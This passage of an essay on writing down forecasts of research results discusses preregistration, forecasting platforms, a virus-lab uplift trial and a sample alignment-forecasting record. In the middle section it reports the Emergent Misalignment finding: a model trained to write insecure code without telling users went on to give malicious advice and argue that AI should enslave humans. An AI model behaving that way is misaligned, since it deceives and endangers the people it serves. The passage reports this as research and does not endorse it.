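But the study compared only what presenters reported afterwards, and didn't check their answers against earlier predictions. Suppose two presenters both call their result "fairly expected", but one had predicted it and the other had predicted the opposite. The second shows hindsight bias, yet the comparison treats them alike. The presenters also chose whether to preregister. If people with firm, well-founded predictions preregister more often, more of their results really were expected, and this could hide a reduction in bias. According to the project's page, *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, preregistration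 was unrelated to hindsight bias, but self-reports of this kind can't establish that. A direct test would have researchers record numerical forecasts before collecting data, then have half of them reread their forecasts before saying how expected the result was.

The Nixon study had already given reason to expect little effect, since students who had made forecasts were about as biased as those who hadn't. A written forecast helps only if someone looks it up and uses it.

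### Forecasts of research results

The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers should collect forecasts of a study's results before anyone knows them. They launched the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that has gathered 76,313 predictions on 150 studies. Researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and forecasters answer without seeing each other's predictions. Vivalt told Behavioral Scientist that collecting forecasts could make journals more willing to publish studies that find no effect, because such a result is informative if everybody expected an effect.

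DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters expected treatments to work better than they did, though the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. Expertise in a study's field didn't make people more accurate, and people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

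*SciPredict* (2026) seems to contradict the finding on confidence. Experts in the natural sciences predicted only about 20% of experimental results correctly, but their accuracy rose from 5% on questions they considered infeasible to answer without running the experiment to 80% on those they considered most feasible. Both findings can be true if people can tell which questions are easier even though the most confident people aren't the best forecasters.

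Expert forecasts can also be no more accurate than a simple rule. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts* describes a tournament in which 86 teams of social scientists predicted social trends month by month for a year. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models, such as carrying the historical average forward. Although their forecasts predicted the trends poorly, they are still a good record of what social scientists expected.

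### Forecasts of AI safety results

In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help novices do the kind of laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. It randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models, and counted how many completed three core tasks within eight weeks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 77 people predicted before the results were known. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

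| | Success with the internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five successful people in the internet group and four in the language model group. With so few successes, the true success rate with language models could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. So the overall forecast of 27% was much too high, while the 12% forecast for the internet alone may have been about right. Anyone who now thinks that a chatbot obviously couldn't replace practice at the bench can check what the virologists expected before the results were known.

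The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, and said how later trials would change their estimate. The median was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with language models and 5% without. The real results surprised most of them but didn't change their view of the danger very much. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

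Another survey concerned alignment rather than misuse by people. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model also began giving malicious advice and arguing that AI should enslave humans. When a critic on Twitter called this unsurprising, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, replied that they had checked. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, researchers who didn't know the results had rated a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and found the real ones highly surprising. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls it "a little survey", so it is only modest evidence about the field as a whole. The critic answered that he disagreed with the researchers in the survey, but without a dated prediction from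 him, nobody can check what he would have expected.

Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't have predicted that training a model on insecure code would make it behave badly in general, and that this was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He thought it suggested that a model's good tendencies, such as writing secure code and behaving decently, are linked. Someone else could as easily have called it bad news, because a narrow flaw in the training data had such a broad effect. Since both readings are sensible, forecasters should write down beforehand which results would make them more hopeful.

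### What to write down

Emergent misalignment is also a good problem for a sample record. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict such failures from the training data, before anyone trains the model. They use more than 5,000 cases, each combining a model, a set of training examples and a kind of misbehaviour, such as deception. A case counts as a failure if training makes the misbehaviour significantly more common, and by more than harmless training does. On a test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did about as well as random guessing. The best system got 69.7% right. It has a language model rate how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour, then uses a simple formula to combine the rating with facts such as how often that failure usually occurs.

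A record made in December 2026 might look like this, with estimates invented for illustration:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem | Predict from the training data, before training, whether a model will start to misbehave |
| What counts as solved | At least 85% of predictions are right on 400 new cases, half of them failures. An outside tester uses the original multiple-choice tests, with models and data the solvers haven't seen |
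| Solver and tools | Three researchers working full time from 1 January 2027, with the language models on sale that day |
| Expected effort | 20 to 200 researcher-months, with a 10% chance that it takes less and a 10% chance that it takes more |
| Chance of success by a date | 30% by 31 December 2027 |
| What would change the forecaster's view | Success would raise their belief that present methods will be enough to align superhuman AI from 50% to 58%. Failure would lower it to 46% |

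The forecaster can check the effort estimate against the estimated chance of success. Three people do 36 researcher-months of work in a year. If each doubling of effort between 20 and 200 is equally likely to bring success, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the share of that range below 36 is ln(36/20) / ln(200/20), or about 26%. The chance of success within the year is then 10% + 0.26 × 80%, or about 30%. Someone who had written a 70% chance next to the same range would notice the contradiction in time to reconsider.

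The last row depends on two further estimates, which the forecaster should also write down. In this example, they are a 35% chance of success if present methods will be enough and a 25% chance if they won't. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises the forecaster's belief that present methods will be enough from 50% to 58%. With these estimates on record, the forecaster can't easily claim after a success that it proves alignment is easy, or that it shows nothing.

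Several people should fill in the record separately, since neither expertise nor confidence guarantees a good forecast. A language model could fill one in too. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a system to predict which of two AI research ideas will work better. It was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, well ahead of human experts, and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, whose results it couldn't have read.

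The record also needs a date that nobody can dispute, which a public page that keeps its earlier versions would provide. Hubinger's odds from early 2024 lack such a date.

### How records fail

Vague success criteria are the most common weakness to look for. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) warn that poorly specified predictions are hard to evaluate and easy to defend afterwards. In the original tests of alignment forecasting, only about 22% of cases were failures. If the success criterion in the sample record had been "85% accuracy" on cases like those, a program that always predicted "no failure" would score about 78%, compared with 50% on a set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures.

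The record should also name the kind of test the estimate applies to. When Chen, Lee and their co-authors used their method to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the models trained on the rest usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but an audit of their behaviour in open-ended conversations showed little benefit. A forecaster who cares about conversations should therefore name a conversational test.

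Even a numerical target can lead to arguments. AI models scored lower on one benchmark in 2025 than forecasters expected, and one possible explanation was that faulty questions had capped the scores at 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues against this explanation because probably only 5–10% of the questions were faulty, and the models had between them solved 87%.

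Records also go out of date when tools change. If a new model solves the forecasting problem in a weekend in June 2027, that won't show whether the 30% in the sample record was right, because the estimate assumed the models of January. A forecaster can prepare for this by adding a second estimate for whatever tools exist by the deadline. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which programmers made a similar pair of estimates. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, before the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on that task.

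People may publish only the forecasts that turn out right. Suppose 20 researchers privately predict five yes-or-no results by tossing a coin. There is a 47% chance that at least one of them gets all five right, and if only those with perfect scores publish, readers may take their luck for skill. Publishing every forecast before the results are known and scoring all of them afterwards prevents this. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports both the successes and the misses of the previous year's survey. The combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much AI would matter to the public.

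After a problem has been solved, people can still make predictions about evidence they haven't seen. Gill and colleagues suggest that historians publish predictions, with levels of confidence, before they open an archive. Someone who wants to judge how hard a proof was could do the same before reading the mathematician's notebooks, for example by writing down a 70% chance that they contain at least three abandoned approaches. If the assessor then checks this written prediction and finds only one, the problem may have been easier than they thought. If they find eight, they probably underestimated its difficulty.
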